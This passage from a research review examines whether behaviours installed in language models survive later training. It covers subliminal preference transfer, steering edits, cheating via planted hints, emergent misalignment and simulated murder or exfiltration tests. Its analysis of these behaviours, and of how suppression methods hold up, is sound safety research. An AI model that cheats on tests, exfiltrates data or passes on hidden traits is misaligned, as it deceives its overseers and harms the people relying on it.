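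Decay was also slower than the formula predicts. If each step kept 0.556 of the preference, only about 0.003 would remain after ten steps. The first step differs from the rest because its teacher had trained on text about owls, while every later teacher had trained only on numbers. But the later steps also kept a growing share of the visible preference, averaging 0.86 per step over generations one to five and 0.93 over generations five to ten. For the probe, the averages were 0.955 and 0.985. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference eventually disappears or settles at a low level.

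Expression also depended on the system prompt. Every student had trained under Qwen's default prompt. When the researchers replaced it with an empty one, the tenth-generation students never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, although the original teachers still mentioned one in 75 to 87% of theirs. The probe's value fell to about 30% of what it was under the default prompt. Expression seems to have become conditional on the default prompt.

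To check whether the preference was still there, the researchers took the difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model as a steering vector. At high strength, the vector made the model name owls in 19% of answers under the empty prompt. Vectors from chains that had not passed on the preference had no such effect. However, the vector was nearly as large as the activations it altered, so the student may have been far from expressing the preference.

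The chains may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three first teachers for the unusually large share of their outputs that passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in random seed, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight named the owl in every test answer. The chain that began with very little usable data never passed on the visible preference. The researchers also gave the first teachers their trait by fine-tuning, so the decay rates might differ for a teacher controlled by an instruction or a steering vector.

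### Whether to keep the instructions in the training input

Two studies of AI agents reach opposite conclusions about whether to delete the instructions that shaped the training examples. Both concern skills, written procedures for tasks such as debugging or checking a claim.

Liu and colleagues searched 3.35 million recorded agent sessions for successful ones in which the agent had loaded a general-purpose skill and followed it. Claude Opus 4.8 then deleted the request for the skill, the document it returned and the agent's remarks about using it, but kept the work that followed. It also checked that each edited session still made sense. The researchers trained models on the edited sessions and, for comparison, on the same sessions with the skill material left in.

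The test contained 348 tasks, each starting just before the original agent loaded a skill. The model continued for up to three rounds without the skill's document, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the result from 1 to 5.

| Model | Skill material in training | Change in grade | Preferred to the original model | Requests for a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no training | – | – | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | removed | +1.23 | 82.8% | 2.6% |
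| Qwen3-8B | kept | +0.42 | 58.9% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no training | – | – | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | removed | +0.45 | 62.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | kept | −0.37 | 35.1% | 59.5% |

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMaster*, found the reverse. In their system, an AI agent writes skills for a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, and selects 512 of the teacher's sessions for training. The students were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. For each of three kinds of task (using a computer terminal, searching the web and writing software), the researchers trained one copy of each student with the skills in the system prompt and another with them deleted. They tested every copy without the skills, and those trained with the skills scored higher in all six comparisons, by 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points.

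The studies differ most in what each model learned to write. In the first study, training reinforced requests for a skill as part of the output, so a model trained on the unedited sessions learned to ask for a document at the point where the test began. The test withheld the document, and asking for it used up one of three rounds. The model may therefore have received a low grade because it had learned to look up the procedure rather than because it had failed to learn it. In AutoMaster, the skills were already in the system prompt, so the student never had to request them. The outputs it learned to write were the same with and without the skills, so only the AutoMaster comparison isolates the effect of having the instructions in the prompt.

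A separate test by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. It used tasks that depend on a specialised skill, such as one containing private information. After training only on edited sessions, the 8-billion-parameter model requested a skill in 13.2% of these tasks, down from 50.0%, and the larger model in 7.0%, down from 65.4%. Deleting the requests from the training sessions had taught both models to request skills less often, even when they needed them. Adding one unedited session for every four edited ones returned these rates to about their original levels and raised those in the main test to 19.5% and 30.2%.

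The two studies also differ in how thoroughly they removed the instructions. Liu and colleagues cut remarks that referred to the skill. Chen and colleagues deleted the skill from the prompt but left the teacher's reasoning unchanged, and some of that reasoning refers to the skill or explicitly applies its rules. A student trained on such a session learns to refer to a skill that is not in its prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping the reasoning helps the student learn when a rule applies. In one session, for example, the teacher used a rule from the skill to determine that a script's permissions did not need to be changed.

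The success of keeping the instructions seems to conflict with the results of inoculation prompting. The additive model shows when the conflict should be small. Suppose the control raised the examples by kc points, and the same instruction raises the student's own score by m points during training. The student then ends at

T_after = b + λ(kc − m)

If a model trains on its own instructed answers with the instruction still present, m equals kc and the model learns nothing. In AutoMaster the teacher is a different model, and its skills may change a small student's behaviour much less than they change the teacher's. With the earlier numbers and m = 10, the student ends at 50 instead of 59. Under this formula, keeping the instruction still lowers the student's result, so the gain in AutoMaster must come from an effect the formula leaves out, such as learning when a rule applies.

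Variety in the training data could also help. AutoMaster's skills vary from task to task, and its training sets can include sessions written without one. The student may therefore be less likely than a model inoculated with one fixed instruction to work well only when a particular text is present.

Neither study directly measured whether the behaviour described in a skill persisted. Chen and colleagues measured success on whole tasks, while Liu and colleagues had a judge grade short continuations. In the first study, the edited training helped the smaller model as much with 120 skills absent from its training data (preferred in 82.2% of cases) as overall. The model may have learned better general working habits instead of particular procedures. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on comparable sessions written without a skill, which a strict test of persistence would require. AutoMaster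 includes such a comparison, and its students did worse in all six settings when the agent could select only from sessions written without its skills, so the skills had a lasting effect on performance.

The gap in AutoMaster is also small enough that the experiment should be repeated. Each reported score averages three evaluations of one trained model, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. If keeping the skills made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, keeping them would give the higher score in all six about once in 64 tries. The gaps in SkillCore are much larger, but it also used only one training run per condition.

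Two changes to the experiments would test whether the results conflict because of what each study removed. The first is to train on Liu and colleagues' unedited sessions but exclude the requests for skills from the loss, so that the model sees the requested document without learning to ask for it. The second is to remove both the skills and every reference to them from Chen and colleagues' sessions. If this explanation is right, the first change should shrink the advantage of deletion in SkillCore, and the second should shrink the advantage of keeping the skills in AutoMaster.

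## Whether a behaviour survives later training

When training installs a behaviour, withdrawal means that training stops reinforcing that behaviour and continues on other data. A company that fine-tunes a released model on its own documents does this, usually unintentionally, to every behaviour the original developer trained into the model.

### Short answers written into the weights

Glass and colleagues studied steering edits, which developers could build into a model's weights before release, because nobody knew whether the effects would survive ordinary fine-tuning. To make answers shorter, they found a direction d, of length 1, by comparing activations with and without a request for a brief answer. They then changed the matrices through which layers add their output to the model's activations:

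W′ = W + a·d(dᵀW)

The term dᵀW is the part of the matrix that produces output along d. The edit increases that part by the fraction a and leaves the rest unchanged, so a = 0.5 increases a layer's output along d by 50%. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this can only amplify what the model already does, because a layer with no output along d still has none after the edit. An optimiser set a separate strength for each layer to shorten the answers while changing the model's output on ordinary prompts as little as possible.

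The researchers edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then updated all their weights through either supervised training or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. To measure brevity, they asked 300 questions that invite long explanations and added a request for a very brief summary. The scores therefore measure answer length when the user asks for brevity, which may differ from a model's usual length.

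The table gives the average answer length in tokens. Preservation is their name for retention.

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised training | Preservation, supervised | After reinforcement learning | Preservation, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
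| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

Preservation averaged 0.73 after supervised training, but none of the five models scored close to that. The three Llama models kept all their brevity or became briefer still, while SOLAR lost all of it. Taking the ratio of the average lengths gives 0.83, because Qwen3-14B then counts for less. Its answers were already so short that the edit removed only about 14 tokens, and regaining 10 of them lowered its preservation to 0.29. SOLAR's result is harder to discount because its answers grew by 56 tokens.

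Each figure comes from one training run, so some of the spread could be chance. When Glass and colleagues repeated one of their reinforcement learning runs five times, preservation had a standard deviation of only about 0.013. They did not repeat any runs in the supervised setup, which is where the models differed.

These results can't establish whether supervised training or reinforcement learning preserves a behaviour better, because the two setups used different data and different amounts of training. The supervised setup made 1,024 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while the reinforcement learning setup made about 420 at 10⁻⁶. Brevity may have lasted better under reinforcement learning simply because the weights changed less. Glass and colleagues therefore make no formal comparison.

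### How behaviour can return while the edit stays

If later training had restored SOLAR's long answers by undoing the edit, the matrices would write along d about as strongly as they did originally. The vector recovery ratio tests this:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A recovery of 0 means the direction has kept its edited strength, and 1 means it has returned to its original strength. In the supervised brevity runs, recovery averaged 0.0004 and never exceeded 0.001, even though one of them removed SOLAR's brevity completely.

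Part of the reason is that the ratio measures only changes in the length of dᵀW. Suppose dᵀW was (3, 4), with length 5, and the edit made it (4.5, 6), with length 7.5. If training then adds (−0.06, −0.08), the length falls to 7.4 and recovery is 0.04. If it instead adds (−0.08, 0.06), a change of the same size at right angles to the edit, the length hardly changes and recovery is about 0. In the supervised brevity runs, fine-tuning's updates were 1.65 times as large along d as along random directions, but they mostly did not oppose the edit. Measured directly, the updates cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the study's 20 runs, which include runs on a second behaviour.

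The size of the updates also matters. Across all runs, the change along d averaged only 1.2% of the original weights' strength in that direction. Reversing an edit that doubled that strength would have required a change more than 80 times as large. The edit may therefore have survived more because ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights so little than because steering is especially durable.

Small changes can still restore long answers, because length depends on the whole network. Later layers could learn to respond less to the amplified direction, or other weights could make longer answers more likely without involving that direction. Training can produce any combination of changes that makes the training text more probable, and nothing favours the one that reverses the edit.

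Glass and colleagues did not trace how the behaviour recovered in their models, and examined only the two kinds of matrix that held the edit. They suggest that the old direction may no longer control the recovered behaviour. Applying the same steering again after fine-tuning would test this. If answers became short again, the direction would still have an effect, but something else would be outweighing it. If answers stayed long, the network would no longer be relying on the direction. In either case, finding the edit in the weights is not evidence that the model still behaves as intended.

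### Subtracting what happens to an untreated model

Later training also changes models that never had the behaviour, and researchers who ignore this can mistake a general change for a relapse. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured both kinds of change in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They studied models' tendency to follow hints, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Consistency training reduces this tendency by teaching the model to answer the same way with and without the hint. They compared four versions of the training, which match the model's written answers, its activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the hinted answer.

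The researchers then fine-tuned the treated models for 125 steps on harmless instruction data. In Gemma-2-2B, the four versions lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the version that matches activations lost 62% and the one that matches attention lost 54%. However, the same fine-tuning also made the original models follow hints more often. The correction is

relapse = (treated after − treated before) − (original after − original before)

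Suppose the original model follows 60% of wrong hints and the treated model follows 20%. After both receive the same further training, the rates are 66% and 30%. The treated model's advantage has shrunk from 40 points to 36, so only 4 points are relapse. Its own rate rose by 10 points, a quarter of the original improvement, but 6 of those points also appeared in the original model.

With this correction, the relapse in every Gemma version was indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the largest remaining relapse was in the version that matches activations. It appeared in every training run, but its confidence interval included zero. All the intervals are wide, so the tests could have missed a moderate relapse. Some of the training data for the version that matches written answers came from the same file as the harmless data, which could have made that version look more stable.

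Subtracting percentage points treats a point as the same size at every level. Suppose a treatment cuts hint-following to 2%, and later training raises it to 6% while the original model goes from 60% to 66%. In points, the treated model rose less than the original, so it shows no relapse, even though its rate tripled. On the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the treated model rose by 1.14 and the original by 0.26. The choice of scale also affected the real results. In Llama, the version that matches answer rates removed nearly all following of the trained hint, and on the log-odds scale it relapsed more than the version that matches activations.

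The corrected relapse was small even though the treatment had left the underlying mechanism in place. Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads in the treated models that were known to carry hints to the answer in the original models. This corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. An intact mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will soon return.

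The correction also lowers one of the brevity results. When Glass and colleagues gave unedited models the same reinforcement learning, the models' average answer length fell from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens. The edited models ended at 59.4 tokens, so the gap between edited and unedited models shrank from 47.1 tokens before the training to 36.5 after it. By this measure about 77% of the effect lasted, whereas the preservation score suggests that all of it did. The supervised brevity runs have no such comparison, so training on OpenOrca may have shortened the Llama models' answers and lengthened SOLAR's even without the editing.

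### Data that oppose the behaviour and data that do not

Glass and colleagues expected a behaviour to fade faster when the new data contradict it, and OpenOrca contains little that discourages brevity. A second edit, which suppressed refusals, lost 69% of its effect under the supervised setup and 2% under the other. About 0.1% of the examples in the supervised setup directly opposed this edit. These results fit their expectation, but they never varied the share of opposing examples while keeping the rest of the dataset fixed.

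He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints towards wrong answers, then suppressed the cheating. They tried to bring it back by training the same treated models separately on more examples of cheating and on 6,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning that had nothing to do with hints.

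The cheating rate is how often a hint makes a model switch to the planted answer, counting only questions the model answers correctly without the hint. It was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after the cheating training. The table compares three ways of suppressing cheating. PEARL, the researchers' own variant of GRPO, trains a model to recover from answers that have already started to go wrong.

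| Suppression method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

After supervised suppression, training on 2,000 cheating examples raised the cheating rate by 29.6 points, while training on 6,000 unrelated examples raised it by 5.2. The first 500 cheating examples had little effect. These figures are averages over three training runs. Cheating examples raised the rate more than unrelated ones did for every suppression method.

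The results with unrelated data are limited evidence about whether suppression lasts, because the study doesn't report a cheating model that received the same reasoning training without prior suppression treatment. In Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed to suppress cheating and left the rate at 74.8%, but the rate fell to 5.2% after training on the reasoning data. The models with successful suppression ended at 4.0% and 4.5%. The reasoning examples seem to have reduced cheating by themselves, so the low final rates need not mean that suppression lasted. The failed GRPO model is only a rough substitute for an untreated one, because it had also lost much of its ability to answer questions.

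The researchers repeated the test on emergent misalignment, which they induced in GPT-OSS-20B with insecure code. Training on reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back. In the model with supervised suppression, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### Stage and order of training

Harmless data can nevertheless erase a behaviour almost completely. The clearest case is in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), which uses versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had fine-tuned to be less self-interested. Their training data was answers that Claude Opus wrote from a philosophy of impermanence. The test puts the model in simulated scenarios where it can commit murder or exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of information, and the score is the average rate of the two. The original model scored roughly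 40 to 46%, and the fine-tuned one about 10%.

One version had only this alignment training, while another first went through midtraining on synthetic documents that taught the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on generic questions with answers in the model's own style of reasoning, to preserve its abilities. The models regained the accuracy on hard science questions that they had lost during alignment training, but they also misbehaved more. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement (a retention of 0.12), compared with 39% for the version with it (0.61).

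These figures come from a single training run of each version, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat them as evidence of a direction rather than as precise estimates. The comparison also doesn't isolate the stage of training. The midtrained version received the documents in addition to everything the other version received, so it may have kept the behaviour because it had more training in it. Giving a third model the same documents after alignment training would separate the effect of the stage from the effect of the amount of training. The percentages also use the original model's score from before the harmless training, so they include any change that this training would have caused in an untreated model.

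The order of training made an even larger difference in a related experiment. The researchers added 2,956 generic questions, answered by the original Qwen3-32B, to the 9,963 alignment examples. The misbehaviour score was 4% when they shuffled the two sets together from the start, and 41%, about the same as the original model's, when they trained on the generic answers only after alignment training. Accuracy on the science questions was high in both cases. The 41% result came from an earlier run whose setup did not exactly match the other's, but the differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

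Mixing presumably works because the alignment examples correct the model whenever the generic ones pull it away. Once the alignment examples stop, nothing opposes that pull. The generic answers may also be less neutral than their subjects suggest. Because the original model wrote them, training on them could make the fine-tuned model more like the original in other ways, much as student models in the subliminal learning experiments acquired a teacher's preferences from lists of numbers. This would fit the elasticity theory, which holds that models tend to return to what their earlier training favoured, but the experiment did not test it.

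### How the behaviour got into the weights

A behaviour installed through a low-rank adapter seems to survive later training about as well as one installed by changing all the weights. De la Fuente and Conmy found this when they installed the impermanence philosophy both ways and then applied matched harmless training. The form of the later training made more difference. Continuing to train the same adapter eroded the behaviour more than merging that adapter into the weights and training a new one, or updating all the weights at a low learning rate. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, and de la Fuente and Conmy call them suggestive.

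What the training rewards can matter a great deal. PEARL starts from the idea that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to open well gets little practice at recovering from a bad opening, and later training may push it into just such openings. PEARL supplies the practice in four steps:

1. The misbehaving model answers each training question many times, and the researchers keep the bad answers.
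2. They cut a bad answer at a random point within its first 256 tokens and give the fragment to the model under treatment as the start of its own reply.
3. The model writes several continuations. It also writes several answers from scratch.
4. Each continuation earns a reward for good behaviour, compared with others from the same starting point, and training changes only the probabilities of the words the model wrote itself.

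For emergent misalignment, He and colleagues also gave the original, untreated GPT-OSS-20B the same insecure code used for reactivation. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs. In this experiment, GRPO and PEARL both followed a short stage of supervised training.

| Treatment | Before reactivation | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 | Points below untreated after 18,000 |
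|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.45 | 13.31 | 26.52 | – |
| Training to recognise its own text | 5.23 | 14.12 | 25.68 | 0.84 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.43 | 9.33 | 16.23 | 10.29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83 | 7.21 | 14.82 | 11.70 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on bad openings | 1.56 | 5.12 | 12.54 | 13.98 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 6.28 | 20.24 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.67 | 24.85 |

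The treatments differ by at most about four points before reactivation, but by 24 points after 18,000 examples. Training a model to recognise its own text had reduced misalignment from 29.5% to 5.2%, but it gave almost no protection against further training on insecure code. A low misalignment score straight after treatment is therefore a poor guide to how long the treatment will last.

Training on bad openings does not fully explain PEARL's advantage. When supervised fine-tuning used the same openings, each followed by a corrected answer, its effects persisted only slightly better than those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On the cheating task they persisted no better, with a cheating rate of 35.4% after 2,000 examples. The model seems to benefit from producing its own recovery during reinforcement learning rather than imitating one that someone else wrote.

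Extra computation explains some of the gap between PEARL and GRPO, since PEARL samples up to three times as many answers per question. When He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number of samples but no supervised stage, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 1.50%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. Both figures are low, so PEARL's practical advantage over GRPO with equal sampling is small on this task. The model that graded the answers had also supplied PEARL's rewards, which could have biased the results in PEARL's favour, but PEARL's misalignment after 18,000 examples was also below 1% with three other graders.

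PEARL's effect did not always last longest. In Qwen3-4B, the PEARL and supervised fine-tuning models both had cheating rates of about 7.5% after training on 500 new cheating examples, and after 2,000 the supervised model cheated less. He et al. attribute this to the planted hint, which gives supervised training a specific target. Emergent misalignment has no such trigger, so its treatment has to cover many kinds of misbehaviour.

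Of the three influences, opposing data has the strongest evidence, because He and colleagues changed the later data while keeping the treated models the same. Opposing data largely determines how fast a behaviour disappears, but the impermanence training washed out even without open contradiction. The training method determines how much opposition a behaviour can withstand. Its effect can be very large, but the best method varies with the model and the behaviour. Midtraining appears to slow the loss, but the evidence is one pair of runs in which the more durable model also had more training, so the effect of midtraining itself is unknown.

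## How far the model's prior disposition and steerability explain persistence

The same supervised training removed all of SOLAR's brevity but none of the brevity of three Llama models, so the kind of control and the later training do not fully determine how long a behaviour lasts. Part of the difference may come from what each model tended to do beforehand, or from how easily it could be steered. To test either explanation, researchers have to measure disposition and steerability before they withdraw the control, because a disposition inferred from a behaviour's persistence cannot explain that persistence.

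### Measuring disposition and steerability

The simplest measure of disposition is the model's trait score without any control, but rare behaviours all score about zero. A model that talks like a pirate once in a thousand answers and gives cruel advice once in a billion will probably do neither in a test of 200 answers, even though pirate talk is much closer to its default.

The probability that the model gives to a target answer can separate such cases, because researchers can compute it even for answers the model never writes. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, did this with multiple-choice questions that offered one answer with a trait and one without it:

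propensity = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. If only those two answers are possible, a propensity of 0 means an even chance of the answer with the trait, and a propensity of 2 means an 88% chance.

The same researchers added each steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to the average propensity at each strength, and used the line's slope as the measure of steerability. For example, if propensity rises steadily from −1 at strength −1 to 2 at strength 1, steerability is 3/2, or 1.5 per unit of strength.

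The choice of scale matters here, as it did for relapse. Raising propensity by 1 increases a probability of 50% to 73%, but increases one of 98.2% only to 99.3%, so a behaviour that is already common looks almost unsteerable when the change is measured in percentage points.

The slope used to measure steerability also depends on the range of strengths tested. When Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, trait scores rose until low to moderate strengths and then fell, while the answers steadily lost coherence. For most of the personas they tested, a line fitted to the whole range slopes downwards, as if the vector suppressed the behaviour it was meant to produce. A useful slope has to come from the low strengths, where the answers still make sense.

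Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, steered with instructions instead. They put between one and several statements of principle in the system prompt, such as a statement about being organised, and then asked the model yes-or-no questions about the same trait. Their index compares whole distributions of scores, but it amounts to

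index = (steered score − baseline) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and a rise from 0.30 to 0.35 both give a steerability index of 0.05, but the first uses half of the available room and the second uses 7%. Miehling and colleagues call this room the steering capacity. Dividing the index by it helps to distinguish a model that is already near the end of the scale from one that is hard to steer. With a single statement, Llama-3-8B moved by 0.22 on average towards the traits and by 0.56 away from them. We cannot tell from the index alone how much of that gap comes from unequal room.

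### High on one measure and low on the other

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) measured prior disposition and steerability for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, then recorded how much the score rose under the strongest steering they used.

Without steering, all nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and pursuit of goals, scored at least 70 in both models. Steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss. Hyperbole, by contrast, had a low starting score and one of the largest gains in both models. A strong prior disposition towards a behaviour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for steering to have a large effect on it.

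Some of this contrast arises because a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points. Zeng and colleagues also found that the starting score alone correctly predicted the category of 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. Much of that accuracy is expected, because they used the starting score to assign the categories.

Traits with low starting scores and small gains are better evidence that prior disposition and steerability are separate, since those traits had room to rise. Zeng and colleagues classed one trait in Qwen and five in gpt-oss as either starting below 70 and gaining no more than 10 points, or giving no usable signal. Even these results may reflect a poor steering vector. They could not compute an "evil" vector for gpt-oss because the model refused to write the examples. When they took the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral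 and added it to the original, the average evil score reached 61.6. The original model could therefore be steered toward the trait, although its answers varied widely and some still ended in refusal.

### The argument from disposition

The case for disposition rests on three premises:

- Behaviours differ in how close they lie to a model's defaults.
- Training moves a model to nearby behaviours more easily than to distant ones.
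- A behaviour near the default has less to revert to when the control ends.

If all three hold, behaviours near the model's default should last longest. One could object that if a behaviour was present from the start, the control is not the reason it persists.

Suppose a model scores 80 for flattery before any control, 95 under control and 90 after the control is withdrawn. Its scores for deceit are 10, 70 and 50. Flattery ends much higher because it started at 80. The control added 15 points of flattery, of which 10 remain, and 60 points of deceit, of which 40 remain. Retention, the share of the increase that remains, is 0.67 for both, but the control left four times as many added points of deceit as of flattery.

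Flattery lost fewer points (5 compared with 20) only because the control had added fewer. The premise about reversion is almost true by definition when change is measured in points. The model's prior disposition helps explain persistence only if it predicts a difference in the share of the added points that remains, or in the gap between the model and one that never had the control.

### Differences between behaviours and between models

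Defaults clearly differ, and earlier training seems to have set many of them. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who had not seen their results which of 17 clinician behaviours were desirable. The psychologist chose seven, and six of these, including empathy and trustworthiness, were defaults in both models. None of the ten undesirable behaviours was a default in either model. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits the idea that a model's defaults follow the norms of its training.

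The two explanations of persistence are also hard to separate. If a developer trains a model to be empathetic, that empathy is the lasting effect of a control method, but a company that fine-tunes the model a year later would see it as part of the model's prior disposition.

Behaviours also differ in how easily they can be steered, and they rank in a fairly similar order across models. Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B towards 40 behaviours and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' steerabilities. The correlation fell to 0.59 when they changed the prompts after computing the vectors. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the behaviour, or on the dataset that represents it. If so, steerability might help explain why one behaviour outlasts another, but it is less likely to explain why the same behaviour lasts in one model and not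 in another.

A behaviour's average steerability can hide large differences between questions. For several behaviours, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the answer with the trait was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan, Chanin and colleagues had balanced these labels when they computed the vectors. A study that relates average steerability to persistence could therefore end up comparing answer formats.

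Steerability depends on the control as well as the behaviour. Bas and Novak compared steering vectors with instructions in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Kind of behaviour | Trait score with a vector | Trait score with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

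An instruction made the model imitate public figures about as well as it brought out personality traits, while a steering vector did much worse on public figures. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a figure such as Marie Curie. How easily a behaviour can be steered therefore depends on the method of control, so the claim that easily steered behaviours persist is unclear unless the method is specified.

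The researchers measured these scores under control and did not subtract a starting score, so a high score may partly reflect how the model already behaved. The ranking is also unstable. When the researchers varied the strength of control, characters and matters of style reached the highest scores, and personality traits peaked lower. They also could not predict success from the vectors, since the correlation between trait scores and the distance between examples with and without the trait was −0.05.

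### Whether training moves nearby behaviours more easily

The premise that a model more easily learns behaviours it is already disposed towards has its clearest support in reinforcement learning, which cannot reward a behaviour the model never shows. The case is less clear for supervised fine-tuning. An unlikely behaviour requires more change, but the early updates towards it are also larger, because supervised fine-tuning makes its largest updates on answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

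Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, studied how often models stick to an earlier decision when told to change it. They first asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without a policy, whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 texts from a hate-speech dataset. They then gave the models a more permissive policy and, separately, a more restrictive one. Llama reversed 69.4% of its decisions to remove medical claims under the permissive policy, but only 10.2% of its decisions to allow them under the restrictive one.

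Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did not reliably increase the rate of reversal. The rate rose in two of eight comparisons and fell in six, though three of those six had only about a third of the intended training data. Barreto and colleagues interpret the unreversed decisions as inertia from earlier training, and found most of it where the content was least ambiguous. On this reading, a model's firmest defaults are hard to change through training.

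But their measure counts some correct decisions as resistance. It treats every decision to remove a medical claim as a conflict with the permissive policy, although that policy still requires removing claims that contradict the scientific consensus. Similarly, the restrictive policy still allows claims with mainstream support, so a model that keeps allowing them is following the policy. This may account for much of the 10.2%. It may also explain why Llama, after fine-tuning on the restrictive hate-speech policy, reversed only 5.1% of its decisions to allow texts that were neither hateful nor offensive, since the policy gave it no reason to remove them.

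The experiment also ends while the new policy is still in force, so it does not test whether the decisions that had been hardest to reverse would be the first to return once the policy was withdrawn.

### Resistance during steering

A model can sometimes return to its default before the control ends. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary things while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered towards positions of the human body. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

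Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in only 3.8% of 4,877 answers, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. The larger model also differed from the others in training and design, so the difference in recovery rates may not be due to size. Adding an instruction to get back on track when going off topic raised the larger model's rate to 14.8%, which suggests that resistance to steering can itself depend on a control.

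In a further test that comes close to withdrawing steering, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model an answer that had already gone off topic and let it continue with or without steering. Without steering, the model started again in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. With steering, it started again in 2 to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. Removing steering therefore made a return to the default more likely, as the premise about reversion implies.

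Even so, the unsteered model usually did not restart. The measure counts only announced corrections, so it misses cases where the model returned to the question without saying so. The researchers also steered only towards something irrelevant, so they had no behaviour near the default for comparison. Their results concern answers that go off topic. A trait such as flattery can fit any topic, so it might give the model much less to correct.

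### Elasticity

The most developed theory of reversion is elasticity, which Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. Under this theory, a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining (its initial training on general text) because pretraining used far more data.

The argument starts from compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, since a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible answers, and assume that a model of limited size can learn the tree only down to a certain depth. When it learns from two datasets, the probability at each branch is an average weighted by their sizes:

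p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

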